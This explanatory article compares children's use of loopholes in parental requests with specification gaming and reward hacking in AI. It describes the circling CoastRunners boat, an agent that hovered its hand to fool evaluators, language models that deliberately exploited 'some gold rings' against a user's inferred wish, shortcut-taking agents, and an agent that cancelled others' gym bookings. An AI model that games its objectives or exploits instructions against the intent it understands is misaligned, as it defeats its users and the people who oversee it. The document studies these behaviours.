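# Children's loopholes and AI specification gaming

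## What a loophole is, in a family and in machine learning

Children sometimes do exactly what an adult told them to do in a way that defeats what the adult wanted. Psychologists call this using a loophole, and in recent years a small group of them, mostly at MIT and Harvard, has begun to study how children come to do it. Engineers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems use the term specification gaming for a similar behaviour, in which a system meets the objective its designers wrote down but misses the purpose they wrote it for. Writers in each field borrow examples from the other, and they disagree about how much the two behaviours have in common.

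### One request and four ways to respond

A father tells his daughter to put the tablet down. She can switch it off, as he meant, keep holding it and watching, or lay it on the table and carry on with the film. A researcher once gave a child this instruction and watched the child do the last of these. The researcher was later senior author on *Loopholes: A Window into Value Alignment and the Communication of Meaning*, a 2025 article in the journal *Cognition*.

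Suppose a father tells his daughter to "put the tablet down", meaning that she should switch it off. Switching it off is compliance, which means doing what the speaker meant. Holding on to it is non-compliance, because no reasonable reading of the request covers that. Laying it on the table and continuing to watch is a loophole, an action that fits a possible reading of the request but not the one the child knows her father intended. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same categories in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children*, but add one for actions too ambiguous to place.

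An honest misunderstanding can look like a loophole. Suppose a parent who wants grape juice asks for "the juice" and the child passes the apple juice. As with the tablet on the table, the action fits the words but not the intention, but this child did not know that the parent wanted grape. In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) used the juice example to show parents what does not count as a loophole. They then described a girl who switches to her PlayStation after her mother says "No more Xbox tonight", and asked the parents whether this was a loophole, a refusal or a genuine misunderstanding.

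Under this definition, the action must fit some reading of the words, and the actor must have known the intended reading. An observer can check the first condition but has to infer the second. The scoring rules that Murthy and colleagues apply to children's inventions cover only the first. This does little harm in their experiment, where the researchers have already asked the children to help a story character be "a little tricky". It matters much more when someone claims that a machine has found a loophole.

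Loopholes also need to be distinguished from non-compliance. *Flirting with resistance*, a study of how children resist their parents, quotes a thirteen-year-old girl who pretended not to hear when her father asked her to do a chore. This was evasive, but by the definitions above it was quiet non-compliance, because she acted as though he had made no request instead of offering another reading of it. The study also lists "minimal compliance" among children's tactics, and this can overlap with finding a loophole. A boy who writes a single word after his father tells him to do some writing has complied minimally, and he has also found a loophole if he knew that his father meant more than one word.

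### Where requests leave slack

Ordinary wording gives children many ways to find loopholes. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) collects parents' anecdotes of loopholes involving quantity, timing, scope, reference and knowledge. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) adds polysemy, where one word has several senses. The examples below come from stories that these researchers wrote for their experiments, based on real incidents.

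| Kind of slack | Request | What the speaker presumably wants | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Do not eat all of the popcorn." | Some appetite left for dinner | The child leaves three pieces |
| Reference | "Do not jump on that couch." | No jumping on the furniture | The child jumps on the other couch |
| Scope | "No more M&M's today." | No more sweets | The child starts on gummy bears |
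| Word sense | "Don't call your brother." | No contact with him for now | The child texts him |
| An unstated next step | "It's time to get in the tub." | A bath | The child sits in the dry tub with his Lego |

The timing in the M&M's rule also leaves a loophole, since a child who stayed awake could start eating them again at one minute past midnight. In the tablet case, "put down" can mean either to lay something on a surface or to stop using it.

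Some loopholes don't depend on ambiguous words. Everyone agrees on what "get in the tub" means, but the father named only the first step of a bath and left the rest to be understood. In another of the researchers' stories, a mother looks at a room full of toys and tells her daughter, "When I come back, I don't want to see anything on the floor." The girl piles everything on the bed. Her mother had named a condition that usually goes with a tidy room, and the girl met it without tidying.

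### Why speakers leave it there

Speakers can be this loose because listeners normally work out what they mean. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) gave the classic account of how listeners do this, and his ideas remain central to pragmatics, the study of how listeners use context and the speaker's goals to interpret words on a particular occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, somebody asks "Could you close the door?", and the listener usually closes it rather than answering "Yes". Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which he thought depended entirely on the speaker's intentions. Listeners infer those intentions by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice involves giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more, trying to be truthful,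 staying relevant and being clear.

A child who answers "Yes" to "Can you pass the salt?" but doesn't pass it has answered the literal question and ignored the request. Careful wording can't completely protect a parent from loopholes. A father who wanted to rule out every loophole in "put the tablet down" would have to mention tables, laps, the phone, the television and tomorrow morning, and his daughter would presumably still find another, such as resting the tablet on the arm of the sofa.

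In Grice's later analysis of commands, someone who says "Close the door" intends the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants the door closed, and to form an intention to close it partly for that reason. A hearer who honestly misunderstands does not recognise what the speaker wants, while one who refuses recognises it but declines to form the intention. Like a child who refuses, a child who uses a loophole knows what her father wants and does not adopt it as her aim, but she behaves as if she had misunderstood him.

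This research often involves what linguists call a scalar implicature, an inference from a weaker word ("some") to the denial of a stronger one ("all"). A person who says "Some athletes smoke" normally leads listeners to conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if every athlete smoked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains, the speaker can cancel the inference by adding "Indeed, all do" without contradiction, so "not all" cannot be part of the sentence's literal meaning. A child can exploit the difference between the literal and implied meanings. If a mother says "You can have some of the biscuits" and her son finishes the packet, he has still eaten some. Children can also do as little as the word "some" literally requires. Murthy and colleagues imagine a father who rules out dessert until his child eats "some beans"; the child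 eats two and holds out a hand for a cookie.

Adults have long described the same gap by distinguishing the letter of a rule, which is its wording, from its spirit, the purpose its makers wanted it to serve. The *Cognition* article opens with soldiers who obeyed only the letter of an order. In 1917, officers ordered a formation of Cossack cavalry to block a march by several thousand mill-workers from Vyborg. The riders arranged their horses into a blockade and then stayed still, as ordered, while the marchers ducked under the horses and walked on. The Cossacks knew what their officers wanted but were unwilling to do it, and open disobedience was dangerous.

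### What the child has to understand

To use slack deliberately, a child needs some theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe, want and intend. Child and Family Blog's *Why children's annoying behavior reflects social understanding* describes a four-year-old who told his mother that he was dressed for school and went out to play in his pyjamas. He knew that she could believe something he knew to be false. He was lying, whereas a child using a loophole doesn't have to say anything false but does have to understand what the parent wants. A child who plans to plead confusion afterwards also needs some idea of what the parent will believe the child understood.

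The plea of confusion depends on plausible deniability, the ability to claim credibly that one misunderstood. Vague words make deniability easier for speakers as well as listeners. *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* (2024) examines how a speaker can back away from an unkind meaning because the words were open to interpretation, as when someone calls a thing "large" without saying compared to what. In the family, the listener can use the same ambiguity, and the girl with the tablet can say she thought her father only wanted it out of her hands.

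Loopholes vary a lot in how credible they sound. In one example that Bridgers and colleagues gave to parents, a child who is told he can't have one cookie replies that he is eating two. He probably doesn't expect to fool anyone, but he may still get something out of it. The researchers proposed that technically meeting a request could reduce the social penalty, meaning the trouble, anger or loss of trust that a person expects for not cooperating, partly through deniability and partly because a clever answer can be funny.

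### When the instruction is a number

In much of machine learning, there is no listener to work out what an instruction leaves unsaid. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries out actions, often in a game or a simulation, and receives numerical rewards according to what happens. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The designers choose the reward function, which is the rule that converts events into numbers. In the standard set-up, nobody tells the agent in words what the task is for, so the designers can convey what they want only through the rewards and the training environment.

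Specification gaming occurs when an AI system meets the literal specification of its objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the AI company DeepMind, and is close to the distinction between the letter and the spirit of a rule. Reward hacking is the kind of specification gaming in which the system exploits the reward or score that people use to train or grade it.

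The classic case comes from 2016, when the AI company OpenAI was training agents on computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people who play it think the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed a high score would reflect a well-run race, and they included the game in an internal test of how well learning algorithms handle racing.

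OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent learned to steer its boat into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The agent still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

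The learning algorithm had worked. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, and they class the boat as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it can start learning before it reaches the goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Here the agent was rewarded for every target it hit but not for finishing, so a boat that circled for ever earned more than a boat that won.

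The designers had a reason for using the score. OpenAI explains that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers end up using imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. The mother who asked for a bare floor also used a proxy. A bare floor usually means a tidy room, and a high score usually means a good race, but a child can find a way to clear the floor without tidying the room, and an agent can find a way to score highly without racing well.

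The two cases have that much in common, and Krakovna and colleagues use the word "loophole" for what such agents exploit. But the girl with the toys understood what her mother wanted. The boat's training gave the agent no request to interpret and no reward for finishing, so nothing in the story suggests that it recognised the designers' purpose and chose another reading. On the definition used for children, the boat's behaviour looks like a loophole, but as far as anyone can tell, the agent lacked the understanding that a loophole also requires. Its behaviour may resemble the tablet case even less than the apple juice case does, because the child with the juice was at least trying to work out what somebody meant.

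The boat, though, is an old and simple case. People now instruct large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in everyday sentences that leave room for interpretation. Murthy and colleagues point out that users probably expect of these systems what they expect of other people. A system that takes instructions in words might work out what the user meant and still do something else, a possibility that did not arise with the boat. How closely the child's act matches the machine's depends on what each knows about the intention behind the instruction, and on why each departs from it.

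## Three views of how a child's loophole relates to AI specification gaming

The girl who lays her tablet on the table and the boat that circles in its lagoon both satisfy an instruction without fulfilling its purpose. Researchers disagree about how much this similarity matters. Psychologists who study children's loopholes have argued that the two behaviours differ in kind, because the girl understood what her father meant, while the boat had no grasp of anyone's intent. AI researchers at DeepMind put people and machines in one category, because in both cases a capable learner found a gap between the stated goal and the real one. Experiments with language models have since led to a third view, that newer systems can tell what a person meant and exploit the wording anyway, which would make them more like the child than the boat.

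### Different in kind

Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* recounts how a child, told by a parent to "hold hands" before crossing a road, held their own hands together. The parent wanted the child to take the parent's hand. The child's response is a loophole only if the child knows whose hand the parent meant, notices that the words can be read another way, prefers to walk alone, and expects the trick to cause less trouble than refusing.

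Bridgers and colleagues (2021) similarly hold that someone who seeks a loophole must understand what the speaker wants, what she herself wants, and the trade-off between the two. Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) argue in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that a machine gaming its task does none of this. The algorithms that people describe as "creative" or "cheating" never work out what their designers intended, so they never choose to depart from it. They optimise exactly the quantity their designers gave them, and the designers later realise that it was the wrong one.

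Bridgers and colleagues wrote that current machines do not wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is being lazy by falling down". Murthy and colleagues similarly wrote that complaining about a cheating algorithm is like saying a bridge fell because it didn't want to stay up.

The comparison works because "lazy" only explains the conduct of someone who could have made an effort and chose not to. A bridge can't do that, so engineers who investigate a collapse examine the loads, steel and drawings. A designer who thinks the boat cheated may look for a motive in the agent when the fault is in the scoring. When Bridgers and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Cognition* in 2025, they added that guarding against this behaviour is a major challenge for AI safety whatever the machine intends.

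Comparing the boat to a collapsed bridge gives a good reason not to credit the boat with a motive, but it leaves out the part of the boat's behaviour that looks most like cleverness. The boat's training tried many manoeuvres and favoured the ones that scored, whereas a bridge doesn't collapse through any such search. Unlike a collapsed bridge, the circling boat was also very good at something, namely earning points, which is presumably why people feel tempted to call it a cheat.

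The argument also reflects the AI systems of its time. In 2021, the psychologists' example was algorithms that learned to delete games to avoid the negative score for losing. Like the boat, these algorithms had no verbal request to misread. By 2023, Murthy and colleagues were also testing language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they asked the models to judge and invent loopholes for characters in stories, and gave them nothing to gain by using one. They applied the bridge comparison to systems that game a specification, and left open how far language models had the understanding that a loophole requires. Bridgers and colleagues limited their claim to "current" machines, a qualifier that remained in 2025, when such machines also included chatbots that people instruct in everyday English.

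Bridgers and colleagues think studying children can be useful to engineers even if machines lack what the child has. In a 2021 workshop paper, they suggested that a better account of how people work out one another's goals, and how they deliberately misinterpret them, could help engineers design machines that understand people. They also planned to test whether people guard against misunderstanding when they instruct a machine but not when they instruct another person.

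In September 2026, a computer scientist and a security technologist took a similar position in *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026). They write that nobody has yet automated the skill of understanding what someone means and working out how it applies in the world. They point to AI agents that completed their tasks in ways nobody wanted, such as one that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. That agent did something no reasonable person would have asked for, but the example can't show that it failed to understand this, because an agent that understood and went ahead anyway would have cancelled the same reservations.

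### Same in structure

Krakovna and colleagues begin with the example of a student who is rewarded for doing well on homework and copies another student's answers instead of learning the material. The teacher wanted the student to learn but rewarded correct answers. Krakovna and colleagues describe the copying as exploiting a loophole in the task specification, and they say that everyone has met specification gaming, even if not by that name. The student presumably knows what homework is for, but their definition of specification gaming doesn't depend on this.

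The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. As Schneier and Raghavan (2026) put it in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose a student gets 0 out of 10 for skipping the homework, 8 for studying, and 10 for copying from the best pupil in the class. As long as students think only of skipping and studying, the higher mark goes to whoever learned more, so the teacher can rely on marks to measure learning. Once somebody thinks of copying, the highest mark goes to a student who learned nothing.

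More generally, let *V(a)* be how much the designer values an action *a*, and *M(a)* the score it earns. A learner that maximises the score picks the action with the highest *M*. The designer is happy with the choice if that action also has a high *V*. Each action that the learner adds to its list is another chance for the highest-scoring action to have a low *V*, and a more capable learner has a longer list.

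Krakovna and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Even when the specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended. In one of their examples, researchers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking.

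A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to forget because a person stacking blocks would meet them without thinking. The same ingenuity is welcome when the specification is right. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that surprised human experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. They admit they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

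The problem can remain even when a designer tries to avoid it by having people judge the results. In one case, an agent was learning to grasp an object from human feedback. The evaluators wanted it to grasp the object but could reward only what looked like a grasp, and the agent learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping.

The gap may also be in the agent's environment rather than in the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes this distinction and explains that designers leave such gaps because they tend to assume a model will approach a task roughly as a person would, so they don't write down every constraint. Human players may respect the missing constraints out of common sense or physical intuition, but an agent has to respect only the ones built in. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked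 its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designers' goal was sensible, but the simulator allowed a way of moving they had never imagined.

Writers on language models have adopted this explanation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that long-winded answers, flattery and fabricated reasoning all arise because human goals are complex and models learn from simplified scores. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from agents that gamed tasks they had not been trained on. It describes gaming as a structural consequence of capable models optimising proxy objectives, rather than a side effect of particular training choices.

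The homework analogy shows well that a person can respond to a badly chosen measure much as a trained agent does, and that a teacher could fix the problem without knowing what the student was thinking. But the student is closer to the boat than to the girl with the tablet. He is after the mark, and the boat's training favoured points, whereas the girl doesn't care whether the tablet is down. She wants to watch the film, and her father's request is in the way. Someone who took "structure" strictly might group the student with the boat and leave the girl out. Many teachers forbid copying, though, and a student who copies then breaks an explicit rule, which the boat never did.

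### Converging

A language model can face a problem more like the girl's, because one person can give it a goal and another can make a request that conflicts with that goal. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) set up such conflicts in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They took their requirements for exploiting a loophole from the psychologists: an agent must represent its own goals, infer the other party's goals, recognise that the two conflict, and recognise that the instruction is ambiguous.

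In one of their scenarios, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) instructs the model to keep as many gold rings as it can and to comply with the user. The user then asks for "some gold rings". The model can hand over several rings, none, or a single ring that it counts as "some". In such scenarios, some of the stronger models gave away a single item even though they correctly answered a separate question about whether the user wanted one or more than one. These models mentioned both the ambiguity and the competing goal in their written reasoning.

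If that is what happened, the bridge is the wrong comparison for these models. Predicting the boat's behaviour requires looking at how the game awards points, but to predict what a model will do with "some gold rings", we need to know what else it is trying to achieve, what the user probably meant, and what other readings the words allow. Psychologists ask the same things about the girl with the tablet. Choi and colleagues also draw a parallel with child development. The ability appeared in larger models, which they say fits the idea that loopholes depend on theory of mind and on weighing costs and benefits, abilities that develop later in childhood.

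They don't claim that the models' behaviour is the same as a child's. They take no position on whether language models truly represent beliefs about anyone's intentions, and they warn that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote about their own work. Agents that took a shortcut often identified it, and many presented it as a successful strategy. This is further evidence against the view that such systems have no idea what they are exploiting. Still, an agent can know that it is using a shortcut without knowing that the user would object, and an agent that openly reports the shortcut isn't behaving much like a child who hopes to claim a misunderstanding.

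*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) distinguishes representing a person's goal from acting on it, both of which are ordinarily called "understanding". The paper tested whether language models internally represent what the sender of a message is trying to accomplish. All the models did, but some still responded to the literal content. They had no competing goal, so they were not exploiting a loophole. They were more like a guest who knows that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request but absent-mindedly answers "Yes". Someone who saw only the reply might wrongly attribute it to ignorance or mischief.

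A psychologist could grant that language models now recover intended meanings but reply that the girl's wish to see the film is her own, while the model's goal of keeping gold rings came from a sentence in its prompt. Someone who thinks the behaviours share a structure could reply that Choi and colleagues have written another bad specification. The instructions in the prompt were to keep as many rings as possible and to comply with the user, and a single ring satisfies both as written. On that reading, the model's understanding of what the user wanted does not help explain the result.

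### What should happen if something changes

The differences between these views matter partly because they have different implications for what would happen if the actor understood people better, the speaker chose clearer words, or the incentives changed. The views' holders have made few direct forecasts, so these implications are drawn from their arguments.

| Change | Different in kind | Same in structure | Converging |
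|---|---|---|---|
| The actor understands people better | A child makes fewer honest mistakes but gains the means to use loopholes. A machine that only maximises a score carries on as before | Understanding makes no difference by itself. Greater ability exposes more gaps | Accidental misreadings fall, and deliberate ones rise where goals conflict |
| The wording is clearer | Honest mistakes fall. An unwilling child looks for another reading | Gaming falls as the measure approaches the goal, but any gap that remains is still open to a capable learner | That loophole closes, and the system has to comply, refuse or find another |
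| The incentives are different | A child has less use for loopholes when she shares the adult's goal or can safely refuse. A machine has no trouble with a parent to avoid | Behaviour follows the new reward, including any gaps in it | Loopholes fall when the system's other goals no longer conflict with the user's |

The views disagree most sharply about comprehension. Bridgers and colleagues hope that a better account of human understanding will lead to safer machines, and it may well do so for a system that misreads people by accident. But by their own definition, a machine that could work out what people meant would have one of the abilities it needs to exploit a loophole. Whether it did so would depend on its goals. In Krakovna and colleagues' view, the danger grows with ability in general, so designers need to get better at specifying tasks as quickly as agents get better at finding unintended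 solutions.

Nobody expects clearer wording to solve the problem completely. Schneier and Raghavan borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told there is, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Asking for "water to drink" would fix that exchange, but Schneier and Raghavan argue that nobody can list every caveat and exception in advance. People manage because a competent listener makes a reasonable guess or asks. A few more words will usually be enough for a child who is honestly confused, but they will help much less with a child who has correctly guessed what the parent meant and would rather not cooperate. If language models are becoming more like the second child, better prompts will reduce their mistakes more than their use of loopholes.

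The psychologists make the most specific prediction about incentives. Bridgers and colleagues report in *Cognition* that adults expect others to exploit loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing has bad consequences. *Learning Loopholes* finds that children also expect more loopholes when goals conflict. A parent who punishes refusal more heavily might therefore get more loopholes as well as more obedience. In machine learning, a penalty is another part of the score, and an agent can game it too, as the hovering hand did with human approval. Choi and colleagues leave open how their models would respond to punishment, since each trial was a single exchange with no feedback. They note that people might use fewer loopholes after facing bad consequences for one.

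### The questions that separate them

The three views differ mainly on whether the actor knows what the speaker meant, what drives the act, and what makes it more or less frequent. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a language model might know exactly what a user wanted and still act as it does only because training rewarded similar behavior. The psychologists would then be wrong about its understanding, but might still be right that it has no motive like a child's.

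It is hard to tell whether even a child knew what was meant. A boy who can explain his mother's meaning to a researcher may not have been thinking about it when he ate the biscuits, and the same doubt applies to a model that answers a separate question about a user's wishes. Motives are harder still to determine, because the girl's interest in her film, the boat's points and the model's instruction to keep its rings can all lead to an act that fits the words but defeats the purpose.

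How often loopholes occur is easier to study, because a researcher can change the wording, the conflict between goals or the consequences of refusing, and count the loopholes that result. If a system's loopholes become more or less frequent under the same conditions as a child's, the case for convergence gets stronger. If their frequency responds only to changes in the score, the boat example is probably still a better guide than the child.

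## When children begin to use loopholes, and how often

A 2021 paper by Bridgers and colleagues reports a survey of 260 parents in the United States, who described 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said that 60 percent of the children had used loopholes, typically starting at five or six. The survey became the first of four studies in *Learning Loopholes*, published in *Child Development* in 2025.

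### What the parents reported

The parents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read a definition of loophole behaviour with some examples and then classified what a child did in each of two short stories. Ninety-three percent of parents recognised the loophole in one story, and 91 percent recognised that the child in the other simply didn't comply.

The parents then said, for each of their children, whether the child used loopholes now, used to, or never had. If the child had ever used them, the parents also gave the ages at which this began, was most frequent, and ended (if it had), and said how often it happened.

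Parents reported that 191 children (45 percent) were using loopholes at the time, 62 (15 percent) had stopped and 172 had never started. On average, they said loophole use began at age 5.6, peaked at 7.4 and ended at 9.3. During that period, children came up with a new loophole once every few days to once every few weeks. Parents ask for things many times a day, so even a child who used a loophole every few days was responding to most requests in some other way.

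An article on the science website BOLD about the 2025 publication gives the same number of parents, 60 percent figure and approximate ages. The split between current and past users, the exact averages and the frequency come from the 2021 paper.

Children started using loopholes at about the age the researchers had predicted, which was between about five and seven. They expected this because children of that age are getting better at thinking about what one person believes about another person's beliefs and at comparing how likely different events are. Using a loophole seems to require both abilities. The match gives their explanation some support, but a lot else changes in a child's life at five or six, including school, and the survey didn't measure either ability.

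In a later experiment from the same project, researchers asked children to invent loopholes for characters in stories. The children improved between ages five and seven and could do it reliably by eight, according to Scientific American. This gives some independent support to the parents' reports, since it suggests that children become able to find loopholes at about the age when parents say they start using them. The experiment can't show when a child first tried a loophole on a parent.

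### How far to trust the ages

Some parents said their children had started using loopholes at two. Bridgers and colleagues think it more likely that these children had honestly misunderstood. A two-year-old who hears "No more M&M's" and reaches for the gummy bears may think the rule covers only M&M's.

The two test stories couldn't screen out this mistake, because neither showed a confused child. They tested whether parents could tell a loophole from a refusal, but the reports about two-year-olds depended on whether parents could recognize an error. The researchers excluded seven parents for failing the check, but if the 93 percent refers to the final sample, about 18 parents who misjudged the loophole story remained in it.

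Parents of five-year-olds could mistake innocent behavior for a loophole, and nobody would notice, because five is a believable age for a first loophole. If many did, children start later than the survey suggests. Parents can also mistake an early loophole for innocent behavior. The survey doesn't show which error is more common, so "five or six" is best read as the age at which parents begin to think their children are using loopholes on purpose.

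The average age of stopping, 9.3 years, has a bigger problem because it comes only from the 62 children who had stopped. It leaves out the 191 who still used loopholes, about three-quarters of all the children who had ever used them.

Suppose four children will stop using loopholes at 8, 10, 12 and 14, so their true average is 11. If a researcher surveys their parents when all four are 11, only the first two have stopped, and the average comes out at 9. This is a serious worry for the real sample because the average child in it was 8.7 years old, younger than the reported average age for giving up loopholes.

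When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers count each of them as having survived at least that long, instead of dropping them from the calculation. Treating children who still use loopholes the same way, so that a ten-year-old counts as stopping some time after ten, would almost certainly raise the average stopping age above 9.3. The paper also plots starting and peak ages for the same 62 children, and these may be too low as well, since a child who starts at eleven is less likely to have stopped by the time her parents fill in a survey.

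The 60 percent figure may be too low for a related reason. The children who had "never" used a loophole presumably include some three- and four-year-olds who had not started yet. If parents identified loopholes correctly, more than 60 percent of children must use one at some point before adulthood.

The parents surveyed may not have identified loopholes correctly or remembered them well. The mother of a sixteen-year-old had to think back about ten years to say when the loopholes began. Parents may also remember funny loopholes, such as sitting in a dry bathtub, better than dull ones because they make good family stories. Because the survey opened with examples, some parents may have looked for similar behavior in their own children's past.

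Reported ages also varied widely around the averages, from 2 to 13 for starting and from 3 to 17 for stopping. Bridgers and colleagues note this spread and the limits of parents' memories, and they present the ages as a possible course of development.

It is also unclear which families the survey represents. All the parents lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and had signed up to answer questions online. They came from a range of regions and educational backgrounds, but they gave no race or ethnicity for 47 percent of the children. Many described more than one child, and a parent who notices loopholes in one child may be quicker to notice them in the next. The 425 children therefore provide less independent evidence than 425 children from separate families would.

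The survey gives good reason to think American parents recognise this behaviour and see a lot of it in the early school years. Its evidence that children grow out of loopholes at nine or ten is much weaker.

### Autistic children

If using a loophole depends on working out what a speaker wants, children who find this harder might use fewer loopholes or start later. *Comparing Developmental Trajectories of Loophole Behavior in Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Broski, 2024) examined this by comparing parents' reports on 202 autistic children and 431 neurotypical children, meaning children without autism or a similar condition. It is an MIT thesis supervised by Laura Schulz, who also worked on the original survey.

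Loopholes were common in both groups. The autistic children started using them significantly later, but the two groups did not differ significantly in when use peaked or ended. Broski suggests that autistic children may follow the same course on a later schedule, but then the peak and the end should also have come later. Perhaps the autistic children caught up after a late start, or the peak and the end did come later, but by too little for a survey of this kind to detect. The age of stopping would again have been hard to estimate if many of the children were still using loopholes.

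Research on language in autism makes it less surprising that autistic children use loopholes at all. The review *Language in autism* (2023) reports that most autistic people have some difficulty with pragmatics, but the difficulty is uneven. Several studies have found that autistic people understand "Can you pass me the salt?" as a request, and some have found that they infer "not all" from "some", although other results conflict. A child who understands both kinds of sentence has much of the skill needed to use a loophole about salt or biscuits.

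The child also has to notice the reading that the speaker didn't intend, which might be harder. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention* (2024) describes an older experiment by Ozonoff and Miller, in which autistic participants tended to hear "Can you…?" as a request even when the context showed that it was a real question. Someone who hears only the request won't think of answering "Yes" without passing the salt. This could help explain a later start, but the experiment tested only one type of sentence, and none of the participants were trying to avoid doing something.

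Parents' judgments are a particular problem in this comparison. Suppose an autistic boy, told to put his phone down, puts it on the table and keeps watching. His mother might think he took her literally and not count it as a loophole, while the mother of a non-autistic boy might call the same act cheek. The survey would then record a later start for autistic children even if both boys knew exactly what their mothers meant. Parents could also mistake an honest literal reading for mischief, which would make loopholes look more common among autistic children than they are.

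How parents joined the study may also have affected the results. A notice on League School's website invited parents of children diagnosed with autism to take "The Loophole Study", an 8-to-10-minute survey from Schulz's laboratory that was probably the one Broski used. The notice gave an example much like the tablet on the table. Parents who had seen their own children use loopholes were perhaps more likely to take the survey than parents who hadn't.

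Broski concludes that autistic people can use loopholes. The survey supports this to the extent that parents can tell a loophole from a literal misunderstanding. The reports about two-year-olds are also doubtful for the same reason, since parents may confuse the two.

### Other ways of not doing as asked

A child who doesn't want to do something has options besides a loophole. Bridgers told Scientific American that lying and partial compliance are two ways around conflicting goals. *Flirting with resistance* reviews observational studies that found that children between two and five also ignore requests, refuse them, negotiate and openly defy their parents. Over those years, they ignore their parents and refuse angrily less often, and they refuse politely and try to negotiate more often.

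By the time most children use their first loophole, they can already say no and make a counter-offer. Loopholes must therefore have some advantage over those responses, perhaps the smaller social penalty that Bridgers and colleagues proposed.

*Flirting with resistance* reports on forty children aged 9 to 13 in Ontario, Canada. Every day for five days, the children recorded requests they had disagreed with or resisted and things they had done that their parents didn't know about. A researcher then interviewed each child for an hour. For *Jamaican Mothers’ Perceptions of Children’s Strategies for Resisting Parental Rules and Requests*, Burke and Kuczynski (2018) interviewed thirty mothers in Jamaica with children aged 8 to 12 and asked each to recall four recent occasions when her child had resisted a rule or request. The table shows how many people in each study described each kind of resistance.

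| Response to an unwelcome request or rule | Canadian children (of 40) | Jamaican mothers (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring, stalling or avoiding | 20 | 20 |
| Negotiating | 21 | 21 |
| Arguing | 13 | 18 |
| Showing displeasure through looks, tone or gestures | 18 | 18 |
| Saying no without a fuss | No separate category | 20 |
| Doing the bare minimum | 12 | No separate category |
| Breaking the rule in secret | 33 | No separate category |

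These figures show how many people mentioned a tactic, not how often they used it, and the two studies defined their categories differently. Neither had a category for loopholes. The closest was "minimal compliance," which twelve Canadian children described. It means following the letter of a request but not its spirit.

Some of these cases look a lot like loopholes. An eleven-year-old boy said he usually tidied his room by throwing things into the closet or under the bed, much like the girl who cleared her floor by piling her toys on the bed. Others are less clear. A thirteen-year-old who had to vacuum the living room did only the parts people walked on most. He may just have done part of the job and hoped nobody would check, without having a second reading of "vacuum the living room" in mind.

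Stalling is easier to tell apart from a loophole. Another eleven-year-old, called to dinner while watching television, would keep answering "one second" until the programme was nearly over and his mother let him see the end. He accepted the request and kept putting it off, without reinterpreting what it meant.

All forty Canadian children were at least nine, and twelve of them still described keeping to the letter of a request, which doesn't fit well with the idea that loopholes fade at nine or ten. The study also cites earlier research that found minimal compliance among teenagers aged 13 to 18. Perhaps older children use fewer of the cheeky verbal tricks that parents remember, but still do chores in ways that technically count. A parent who finds the laundry under a fourteen-year-old's bed may see it as laziness and never mention it in a survey about loopholes.

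Parents may also never notice a loophole. Thirty-three of the forty children described breaking rules out of their parents' sight, including a nine-year-old who played his Game Boy under the covers. This is ordinary disobedience rather than loophole use, but it shows how much parents can miss. A survey of parents will also miss any loophole that they took for compliance.

In the Jamaican interviews, 23 of the 30 mothers expressed disapproval of resistance, and half said they had used physical punishment in response to it. Even so, 20 described a child who simply said no. Burke and Kuczynski take this as evidence that children find ways to assert themselves even under strict control.

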